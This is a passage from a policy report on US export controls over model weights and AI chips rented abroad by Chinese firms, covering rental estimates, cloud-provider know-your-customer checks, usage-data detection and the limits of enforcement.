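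Under the GDPR, the result depends on who employs her. If the company employs her directly, she is part of it, like George, so giving her the key is not a transfer, although the EDPB's example is about a business trip and not a permanent job abroad. If a Shanghai subsidiary employed her, giving her the key would be a transfer, even though she would read the same records in the same way. The arrangement can be unlawful even without a transfer, because the company remains responsible for protecting the records and might have to conclude that nobody should open them in China.

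China's data export rules do not apply when foreign health records come into China. The 2024 rules also let a worker there correct the records and send them back, as long as she adds no personal or important data from China. If a company instead kept a dataset of Chinese patients in Shanghai and let a foreign contractor in Frankfurt query it, Chinese regulators would treat that access as an export.

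### The control on model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone with the weights of an advanced model and enough chips can run it without the developer's permission and more easily remove its safeguards against dangerous requests.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending these weights from one country to another required a licence, whatever the destination, unless an exception applied. Using the model through an app or a programming interface did not require a licence, because the user received answers and not the weights.

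BIS thus defined transfers of models mainly by location. It said it wanted to regulate where the weights were while leaving access to their capabilities open. It chose this approach because weights can be copied, so a terrorist organisation that obtained them even once could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities of that model". BIS planned to presume denial of licences for exports outside a group of 18 allies.

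The rule also avoided a problem with foreign employees. BIS classified weights as technology, so showing them to a foreign engineer in California would ordinarily have been a deemed export. But BIS exempted people who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or the allied countries. A Chinese citizen could work on the weights in an American developer's California office without a licence. BIS had treated the employer as the user, which the Remote Access Security Act still does not do. The exemption did not cover an employee in Shanghai, because sending the weights there would have been an ordinary export to China.

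Several exclusions made the control narrower than its threshold suggests. It did not cover published weights, even after a company had modified them with up to 2 × 10²⁵ further operations, and sometimes more. That allowance was generous, since 2,000 H100s running at peak speed would need nearly four months to perform that many operations. BIS also excluded unpublished models that were less capable than the best published one. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have exempted weaker American models from the control by publishing a strong model.

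BIS probably also left a gap unintentionally. It didn't change the encryption provision, which applies to technology in general. Read literally, the provision would have let an American company store encrypted weights in Brazil without this counting as an export, as long as the company kept the keys, even though BIS wanted strict security for weights stored abroad.

The control would have mattered most in case (b), where the laboratory in Shanghai rents chips in Virginia. The laboratory could still have rented them, but it would have needed a licence to send home the weights of a sufficiently large model, and BIS would probably have refused. BIS warned cloud providers that they might be aiding a violation if they helped such a customer train a model and the customer then exported it without a licence. The remote access rule puts no comparable restriction on the use of chips in Virginia. However,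 the control would have applied only above the limit that Heim and Egan had proposed for cloud customers, which the laboratory's 2,000 chips would take well over a year to reach.

Companies never had to comply, because BIS dropped enforcement in May 2025, the month of the deadline. The repeal in November 2026 removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, but because they no longer have their own entry, they usually need no licence unless the exporter knows of a prohibited user or use, or BIS imposes a requirement on a particular company, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If an American company trains an ordinary commercial model for the laboratory in Virginia, sending the weights to Shanghai is therefore an export, but it probably needs no licence.

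### From files to chips

The encryption provision works because an encrypted file is useless without the key. A Frankfurt storage company can hold a chip designer's encrypted files for years and learn nothing from them, whereas a company that holds 2,000 H100s can use the chips. A regulator can therefore largely ignore where encrypted files are stored, but for chips it has to consider both the firm that holds the hardware and the customers who log in to it.

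A chip that could not run without a key from its manufacturer would be more like an encrypted file. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has a rule on such keys, *Transfer of access information*. The rule covered only technology and software until December 2024, when BIS extended it to "software keys", or licence keys, that let a customer use hardware or renew the right to use it. Such a key needs the same authorisation as the hardware, and if BIS tightens its rules after delivery, the next renewal needs a licence too.

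There is only a weak case for treating the password to a rented chip as a key of this kind, which would have let BIS regulate rentals without new legislation. The provision is about software licences, and BIS would hardly have needed the remote access rule if every log-in were already an export of a key. But the provision could become important if manufacturers sold chips that stopped working without regular renewals. BIS could then influence how a chip in Malaysia is used long after its delivery, much as a cloud provider can influence how a customer uses its chips.

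Data rules often apply as soon as someone is able to open a file, which makes sense because a single copy does all the damage. The engineer in Shanghai could download 20,000 health records in minutes, and cancelling her key the next day would not recover them. Computing power, however, is used hour by hour. A laboratory with a password to 2,000 chips gains nothing until it runs a program, and if the provider cuts it off after a day, it has gained only a day's computing. A regulator can therefore tolerate a small amount of access to chips, but not to a secret file.

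The Justice Department adds up records over 12 months because a buyer can combine ten small deliveries into one large dataset. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP does not cover a period of time. A rule closer to the Justice Department's would count chip-hours over a year, but BIS would need continuing reports from data centres to apply it.

The comparison between a file and an hour of computing breaks down when training ends, because the computing has by then produced a file. DeepSeek's V3 would have taken about five months to train on 757 chips. Its weights occupy roughly 700 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in

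700 × 8 ÷ 10 = 560 seconds,

or a little over nine minutes. A provider that wants to keep the customer from obtaining the model thus has five months to close the account while training is under way, but only minutes once it has finished.

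## Whether renting chips gives a restricted company what owning them would

A location-based rule does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, so its value depends on how well renting can replace owning. If renting is a close substitute, these companies can rent abroad whatever computing power the rule keeps out of China. If they rent little and the US government can see what they rent, the rule may be good enough, since a provider can always close the account.

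### The reported rentals

The best-documented renter is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to PC Gamer's summary of the investigation, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres then sold 32 racks of GB200s for around $100 million to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which had already lined up INF Tech as a customer. The racks are in Indonesia and INF Tech uses them over the internet, although PC Gamer writes that the chips "made their way to China". Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

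At 72 chips per rack, INF Tech has 2,304 chips. Each has a TPP of about 40,000, so their combined TPP is about 92 million, nearly eight times the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million.

Tencent's reported rental is much larger, but the evidence for it is thinner. In December 2025 Barron's reported that the Japanese company Datasection had announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney for an unnamed cloud provider. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, Barron's relied on one person to identify the customer as Tencent, and that person had learned of the connection from business dealings in Japan. Datasection's chief executive told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no" (Asianet Newsable).

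The contract value comes from the Financial Times, which also relied on anonymous sources. In the passage Wccftech quotes, the newspaper put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of the 15,000 chips. Later accounts, including Tan's, attribute all 15,000 to Tencent. Datasection's results are consistent with the story but don't confirm it. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that almost all its AI infrastructure revenue, ¥30.5 billion in the year to March 2026, came through a Tokyo intermediary called NauNau Japan. Datasection says confidentiality prevents it from naming the customer behind NauNau.

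Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) rates a B200, the Blackwell chip in question, at about 2.5 H100s, which again comes to roughly 40,000 TPP. All 15,000 chips would total 600 million TPP, or 50 times the threshold, and a third of them would still total more than 16 times the threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited whole countries, such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, to 790 million TPP each between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

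Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot says the offshore clusters typically use chips from the H100 family and the older A100 family, but doesn't say how many, so the rentals' total TPP is unknown. The rentals are almost certainly above the threshold, because 758 H100s or about 2,400 A100s are enough to exceed it, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model back in 2024.

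The scale of construction in the region also suggests large customers, though it doesn't show who will rent the machines. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data centres under construction in Malaysia, as much as Meta had worldwide a year earlier.

### What clusters of this size can train

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. One H100-equivalent therefore corresponds to 15,832 TPP.

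Leading developers rarely publish how much computing their newest models took. The 10²⁶ operations that worried US officials in 2023 are a low benchmark by now, and 10²⁷ is a reasonable guess for a large training run in 2026. If chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed at 16 bits, INF Tech's cluster would need

10²⁶ ÷ (5,760 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 17 months, for the smaller run. The same calculation gives the other times below. Two data centres serve as comparisons: Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

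| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of threshold | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 12 million | 1 | 758 | 11 years | 106 years |
| INF Tech | 92 million | 8 | 5,760 | 17 months | 14 years |
| Tencent, if it rents all 15,000 chips | 600 million | 50 | 37,500 | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| Horinger | 1.3 billion | 107 | 81,000 | 5 weeks | 12 months |
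| Colossus 2 | 18 billion | 1,500 | 1.1 million | 3 days | 4 weeks |

These times are optimistic for Tencent, whose chips are in two countries, and probably for Horinger, because software for Huawei's chips is less mature.

Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adjust a finished one with further training) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is right if training the new model takes 10²⁷ operations. But the cluster could also train new models that need less computation. It could complete DeepSeek's V3 run in about three weeks, while a cluster just below the threshold would need five months.

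None of the rented clusters with published chip counts could train a leading model of 2026 in a reasonable time. But training one on the Horinger cluster in China would also take a year, so a Chinese laboratory that gave up renting would not find a much better cluster at home.

### Rented computing and China's own supply

Cottier and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images in November 2026. They used the number and size of the cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could draw, and Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that Horinger held 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If Tencent rents all of Datasection's chips, it gets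 computing power equal to nearly half of Horinger's on the central estimate, and to between a quarter and all of it across the interval.

Rentals were also expected to supply a growing share of China's total computing power. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, remote access supplied about 1 million of these, or 22 per cent. Before BIS issued the remote access rule, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million from remote access, which means rentals would have supplied more than two fifths of the growth.

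By comparison, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910Cs by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimates. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, that is about 690,000, less than the institute's figure for rentals. Huawei can't easily make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits its production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as China will supply, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

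The rental figures are much less certain than the sales figures. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post, could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts with the about 16 million H100-equivalents that large US cloud companies hold, of the 20 million sold since 2022, and estimates how much could be left for China after American laboratories have rented theirs. The Institute for Progress's figure of 1 million is near the bottom of this range. IAPS's claim that rentals could raise China's computing power by 60 per cent implies that China has only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own, whereas the Institute for Progress's figures imply 3.6 million.

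The US government may not have known much more. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS was still mapping how Chinese firms rented chips abroad, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. When BIS announced its rule in November, it did not say how much computing was involved (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Classified estimates may exist, but the public record gives little support to the argument that Washington can leave rentals unrestricted because it can monitor them. Journalists needed anonymous sources to find even a customer as large as Tencent, and the number of similar contracts they have missed is unknown.

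### Which uses need the chips in hand

Renting works very well for training. The job runs for weeks or months, it doesn't matter where the machines are, and the customer can take the finished weights home. If the training data include users' records, the main obstacle is China's data export rules. Those rules are less of a problem for a laboratory that trains on public text and code.

Serving a commercial product means running a finished model for its users, so the usefulness of rented chips depends partly on where those users are. A company with customers in Jakarta or São Paulo benefits from chips near them. Chips in Singapore would also be fast enough for users in Shanghai, because the round trip adds only a few hundredths of a second. But what those users type may include personal data, which the company would then be exporting. Rented chips abroad are therefore better suited to TikTok's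 recommendations outside China than to a chatbot for the Chinese market.

A Chinese developer can also reach foreign users without renting chips. If it publishes its weights, any cloud company can run the model for its own customers. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. Rules based on chip location or on restricted customers would not normally prevent this hosting, because the Chinese developer receives no computing power.

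Tan considers cloud computing more than sufficient for intelligence analysis. It is certainly fast enough, and at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. But renting makes secrecy difficult, because an agency that searches intercepted messages on a rented server has to put them there in readable form, and the provider has the technical means to look at them. A careful agency would rent chips only to train a model on harmless material, which would still give it the computing power that is hardest to get in China, and then run the model on its own machines, which takes far fewer chips.

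Renting fails most clearly for weapons that must work without a connection. A drone cannot depend on a data centre in Johor if an enemy is jamming its radio link, and Tan names autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as uses that still require physical chips. However, a drone has no room or power for a rack of GB200s. It carries a small chip that runs a compact model, which the developers may have trained on rented machines. Restricting the sale of data-centre chips therefore does little to keep the small chip out of the drone, and it doesn't stop developers from training the model if they can still rent.

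### What a cut-off would do

Chinese companies would often prefer to own their chips. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that owning can be cheaper, more predictable and less exposed to policy changes. Reported prices support the claim about cost. Indosat paid roughly $43,000 per chip, while Tencent's rental contracts come to at least $80,000 per chip, although the rent also covers electricity, buildings and staff.

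But a Chinese company cannot legally buy Blackwell chips at Indosat's price. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of that site at $6.4 billion, or about $200,000 for the computing power of one B200. The true gap between renting and building is smaller than these figures suggest, because a data centre outlasts a rental contract and Tencent may be paying for fewer than 15,000 chips, but renting still looks cheaper than building with Huawei's chips.

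If rentals become unavailable, Tang and Tran expect some customers to buy hardware instead, including from smugglers. There are already signs of this. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a new quota requiring Nvidia's partners to have 51 per cent non-Chinese business. It also reports that by early November 2026 the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen to $2.8 million. The price rise fits Tang and Tran's prediction, though growing demand for AI could also explain it.

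Chinese companies could also replace rented chips with legal purchases. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 licensing policy could let these companies buy almost a million H200s, which are about as fast as H100s and have more memory. That would roughly match the computing power they were renting in 2026, if Beijing allowed the imports.

Splitting the work among small rentals is realistic only for smaller customers. At 300 Blackwell chips per site, INF Tech would need eight unrelated data centres to stay within the threshold, and Tencent would need 50. A million H100-equivalents would take about 1,300 sites. Smaller sites may also be hard to find, because some sellers have reportedly gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that these sellers refuse to supply "neoclouds", cloud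 companies that specialise in AI chips, if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that some laboratories would train on Chinese chips when Western ones were hard to get, but at extra cost, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If the chips were all 910Cs, the cluster would match 38,000 H100s in computing power, almost exactly what Tencent reportedly rents.

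Forecasts of the damage differ. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers as facing a sudden crisis, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. In October, the Institute for Progress had estimated the gap at about six and a half months, even though the United States had some 16 times as much computing power for training. If rentals supply the same share of China's training as of its total computing power, losing all of them would raise that ratio to about 20. This modest increase may understate the loss, because the rented chips include the best ones available to Chinese developers.

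The effect will be hard to measure even afterwards, because American AI companies are clamping down at the same time on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The institute considers distillation a main reason Chinese laboratories have kept up. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the loss of rented chips will be only one possible cause.

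## Whether a provider can know who its customer is

A provider can cut off only the customers it recognises. Datasection presumably knows whether Tencent uses its chips, but a provider in a longer chain of companies may know only the company that pays it. An access-based rule therefore has to depend on something providers can find out about the customer.

### Location, registration and headquarters

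A provider can most easily learn where users connect from, because every connection has an IP address that roughly indicates a country. A provider that checks these addresses will notice engineers who log in openly from Shanghai. But, as Tan points out, a virtual private network can mask a user's address by relaying traffic through a server elsewhere. Many companies use these networks for ordinary security, so a provider can't treat their use as a sign of evasion.

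A company's place of registration is harder to disguise because it appears in a government register, but it may reveal little about the business. The parent companies of Tencent and Alibaba are registered in the Cayman Islands, so a rule based only on registration would miss both.

A headquarters test covers these companies because their head offices are in Shenzhen and Hangzhou. It also covers their foreign subsidiaries, because it applies to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. But the test can fail if a company moves its management abroad and leaves its engineers in China. It can also fail when the owner is a person. If a businessman in Shanghai personally owns a firm that its managers run from Singapore, the firm has no parent company and its headquarters are in Singapore.

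The first chip controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in October 2022, depended mainly on the destination, so a Chinese company could have a subsidiary elsewhere buy the chips. BIS closed this route with the headquarters test for chip purchases, which it published in October 2023 and which took effect on 17 November. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test, for the most advanced chips, into its new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements. According to CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, exporters were unsure whether the older test had lapsed too.

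The question stayed open for a year, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test still applied worldwide. On 17 June the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the test covers servers and other products containing the chips. This mattered because data-centre chips are usually shipped inside servers.

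### Ownership and control

BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations one by one. Until September 2025, a listing did not automatically cover an organisation's legally separate subsidiaries. If a customer was not listed but its owner was, exporters could treat the ownership only as a warning sign. On 30 September 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which organisations on the Entity List and some related lists own at least 50 per cent.

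Under this rule, the shares of several listed owners add up, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent are enough to restrict a firm. The restriction also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, B is restricted too, even though the listed company's economic interest in B is only a quarter.

The rule applied for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year during the truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on the day the suspension was due to end, extended it to 10 January 2027. If BIS lets the rule return then, chip sellers will have to apply a second test to data-centre owners five weeks before existing services need licences under the remote access rule.

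An ownership test of this kind covers a joint venture in Singapore that is half owned by a Chinese company on a list, even though the venture's ultimate parent might be hard to identify. But it misses the laboratory in Shanghai if neither the laboratory nor its owners are on a list. It also does not cover stakes below half, such as Inspur's one-third holding in the parent of Aivres, the company that sold the chips INF Tech uses.

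An investor can control a company without owning any of its shares. Many Chinese internet companies with shares listed abroad control their businesses in China through contracts, because Chinese law limits foreign ownership. An investor could control a Singaporean firm through similar contracts, or through loans and the right to appoint directors. A test of actual control would cover all these arrangements, but the evidence is in private agreements that a provider sees only if the customer hands them over.

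The five tests give different answers for the following customers, whose staff all connect from Singapore except those of the Dutch company.

| Customer | User's location | Registration | Headquarters or ultimate parent | Listed owners with 50 per cent | Actual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean subsidiary of the Shanghai laboratory | No | No | Restricted | Only if the laboratory or its owners are listed | Restricted |
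| Shanghai office of a Dutch company | Restricted | No | No | No | No |
| Firm run from Singapore, owned by a businessman in Shanghai | No | No | No | No | Restricted |
| Singaporean joint venture, half owned by a listed Chinese company | No | No | Unclear | Restricted | Depends on the contracts |

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule, the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, so the businessman's ownership would only be a warning sign.

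### Checking an order for 2,000 chips

Suppose the laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre would carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also made a condition of some chip licences in a January 2026 Federal Register rule. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists questions and warning signs for companies that sell chips. A data centre can ask its tenants most of the same questions.

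A provider would begin with the customer's name, address, line of business and website, and ask a new customer for its business licence. Warning signs include almost no online presence, a phone number from the wrong country, and an address shared with a blacklisted company. BIS also advises checking whether the company was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began, but this means little by itself because many honest AI start-ups were founded after that date.

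The next step is to check who owns the customer. BIS recommends asking where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign. CM Trade Law advises tracing the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. American banks have to identify everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a business customer, plus one person who controls it. If the subsidiary truthfully names its parent in Shanghai, the data centre's operator knows that it needs a licence. The remaining steps are useful mostly if the subsidiary has lied.

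Payment may reveal the parent laboratory. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, 2,000 H100s would cost about $88 million a year. A company with a dozen employees can't pay that without a backer, and the data centre's operator can ask who the backer is and which bank account the money will come from. But the laboratory could send the money through another subsidiary.

The quantity ordered should also fit the customer's business. In 2025, BIS suggested extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts for advanced chips. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the order would need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. The remote access rule's threshold of 758 H100s corresponds to about one megawatt, so a data centre can need a licence at a tenth of the size BIS singled out.

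The data centre would then ask what the chips are for and have the customer sign a statement. The i2Coalition, a trade association for infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. This is a fair point, since providers do not normally see the models. However, a signature mainly determines who is to blame if the statement is false, and a laboratory that has already hidden its parent company will sign a false statement too.

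If the customer plans to rent the chips to others, the data centre has to ask about those renters too. BIS recommends that every company in the chain pass the export requirements on to the next. It considers an IaaS company's inability to affirm that none of its users are headquartered in China a warning sign.

These answers can be out of date within a week if the customer finds a new investor or asks for more chips. Heim and Egan suggest automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold. Their threshold was for total computation, but under the remote access rule the warnings would come at 379 and 607 H100s. Even banks, with decades of practice, have no settled answer on how often to ask about owners. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by the US Treasury's financial crime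 agency to change how often banks must ask.

### The proposal of January 2024

The US government came close to requiring American cloud companies to make such checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify the identity of their foreign customers. The original concern was foreign hackers, who rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators could identify them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered it to cover AI training as well.

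When the department first consulted the industry, in 2021, it learned that providers collected no standard set of facts about new customers. They normally required an email address and a means of payment.

Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* explains that the 2024 proposal would have required each provider and American reseller to have a written programme for identifying customers, based on its own risks. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* notes that providers would have had to certify their compliance every year. They would also have had to make foreign resellers perform the same checks, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

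*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology think tank ITIF, supported the goal but argued that the measures would be ineffective. Some companies had objected in 2021 that skilled attackers would get around any identity check. This objection is strong when the customer is a hacker, who may need only one cheap server and a stolen identity. It is weaker when the customer is a laboratory that wants thousands of chips for months, because a provider will usually negotiate such a contract in person.

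A better objection is that the proposal was too broad. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that its definition of IaaS included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers, and services that look up internet addresses. These companies would have had to identify huge numbers of customers who never use an AI chip.

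The department did not finalise the proposed rule during Biden's term. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but he left his own 2021 order in place. That March, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the proposal as not enacted. In June 2026 Representative Moolenaar was still presenting identity checks as something for Congress to require. The due diligence in the remote access rule now partly overlaps with the proposal, but it applies only to large amounts of computing power in data centres abroad.

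### Resellers, shell companies and divided orders

A reseller is another company between the provider and the user. If the data centre in Malaysia rents 2,000 chips to a reseller in Bangkok, it can check the reseller thoroughly and know nothing about the reseller's forty customers. The reseller also has a legitimate reason to keep their names secret, since the data centre might offer those customers a lower price. An independent auditor could examine the customer list without showing it to the data centre. BIS recommends using such auditors to confirm what data centres tell chip sellers.

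Shell companies, which have no real business, make ownership harder to trace. Heim and Egan recommended that providers ask for a customer's beneficial owners and key staff. They expected this to be easy because a new US law required companies to report their owners to the government from January 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers can no longer count on customers having this information ready. The law would not have helped with a shell company in Singapore that does no business in the United States.

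A customer can also split an order among several providers, so that each sees only a small customer. Heim and Egan propose that providers compare their lists of large customers using private set intersection, a method that reveals only the names two lists have in common. In one version, each provider scrambles its list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists produces the same code twice, and the other names stay hidden.

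The method works only if both providers have recorded the same identity. If a laboratory uses a different shell company with each provider, the method produces different codes. The providers would have to compare beneficial owners instead of customer names, and identifying those owners is the hardest step of the KYC check.

### What usage data reveal

Providers already record the chip-hours they bill for, so they can calculate the most computing a customer could have done. If the laboratory rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days, it pays for 1.44 million chip-hours, enough for at most a twentieth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold that Heim and Egan proposed. They estimate that reaching the threshold in 60 days would take about 48,000 H100s and $350 million, and no provider would overlook an order of that size. Even in 2023, a customer usually had to negotiate with the provider to get more than 512 AI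 chips.

A provider can't tell from a bill whether the customer trained one large model, trained a hundred small ones or answered questions from the public. Heim and Egan suggest looking at the type of cluster and its network traffic. When thousands of chips train a model together, each works on part of the data, and they repeatedly combine their results so that all continue from the same version of the model. This produces heavy traffic at regular intervals inside the cluster and little traffic to the outside. A finished model that serves the public sends a steady stream of short answers to many addresses, and its activity usually dips at night.

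A provider can observe these patterns without reading any content. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which prevents them from looking into a customer's programs, but they can still count the chips and hours used. Heim and Egan expect the combined indicators to be highly accurate for the largest training runs, but they call their list early research and report no measured error rates.

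Because most large customers do nothing wrong, even a fairly accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 customers are secretly training large models, and that a detector correctly flags 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 19 of the 20 and 49 innocent customers, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. A provider could reasonably use such alarms to decide which customers to question, but they would hardly justify closing accounts.

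The remote access rule covers both training and running a model, so the distinction a provider has to make is between commercial recommender systems and everything else. A recommender that serves shoppers sends short answers to many people and gets less traffic at night, much as a chatbot does. Training looks different for some recommenders, because they store large tables split across many chips, and every chip has to fetch entries from the others. But many recent language models, including DeepSeek's V3, also require chips to exchange data in all directions. A provider might use traffic to challenge a customer who claims to run an online shop but has no outside traffic for months. It is unlikely to be able to use traffic to determine which of two busy consumer services is the recommender.

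A provider also can't tell from usage data who its customer is. The laboratory's training job produces the same traffic whether the laboratory or its subsidiary signs the contract.

### Who pays for the checks

KYC checks reduce customers' privacy, because a company that wants to rent chips has to tell its provider who owns and finances it and roughly what it is working on. The provider may be a competitor that develops its own AI models, and holding this information makes it a target for theft. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to include limits in the 2024 proposal on who else could see these records. Monitoring traffic is more troubling. Heim and Egan advise against measures that intrude on customers' work, partly because customers would move to providers that do not use them.

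They argue that the cost is manageable for providers if the checks apply only to the largest customers. Banks and other financial companies in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, but these companies have to check every customer. Only a handful of AI developers would have come near the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose in 2026 is much lower. A provider with fewer than 758 H100s can't exceed it unless its site is linked to others. But five racks of GB200s do exceed it, and they cost about $16 million at the price Indosat reportedly paid. A young cloud company can easily own that much hardware without having a compliance department. BIS estimates that an exporter needs 29.7 minutes to submit a licence application, which is unlikely to include the time needed to trace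 a customer's owners through three countries.

Small providers are also the least able to get advice. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that BIS is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. A provider that can't find out whether a customer counts as restricted may decide it is safer to refuse, even when the customer is a Singaporean start-up whose only link to China is a founder from Shanghai.

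Having companies do the checking saves BIS effort, but someone still has to catch those that check badly or lie. The Government Accountability Office had already found the agency stretched by controls on hardware alone. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, though only a minority of them had AI chips in 2023. Visiting each one once a year would mean one to five visits every working day. The one-megawatt sites that the threshold now covers would add many more visits.

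BIS would do better to start with the largest tenants. Confirming who uses Datasection's 15,000 chips would account for as much computing power as checking 50 tenants at the threshold.

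## Which country's law reaches a data centre

To find out who uses Datasection's chips in Osaka, BIS needs the cooperation of the company or the Japanese government, because BIS officers have no police powers in Japan. In Virginia, investigators can get a subpoena or a search warrant from an American court. Yet the remote access rule requires a licence for a large Chinese tenant in Osaka but not for the same tenant in Virginia.

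### Chinese companies on American soil

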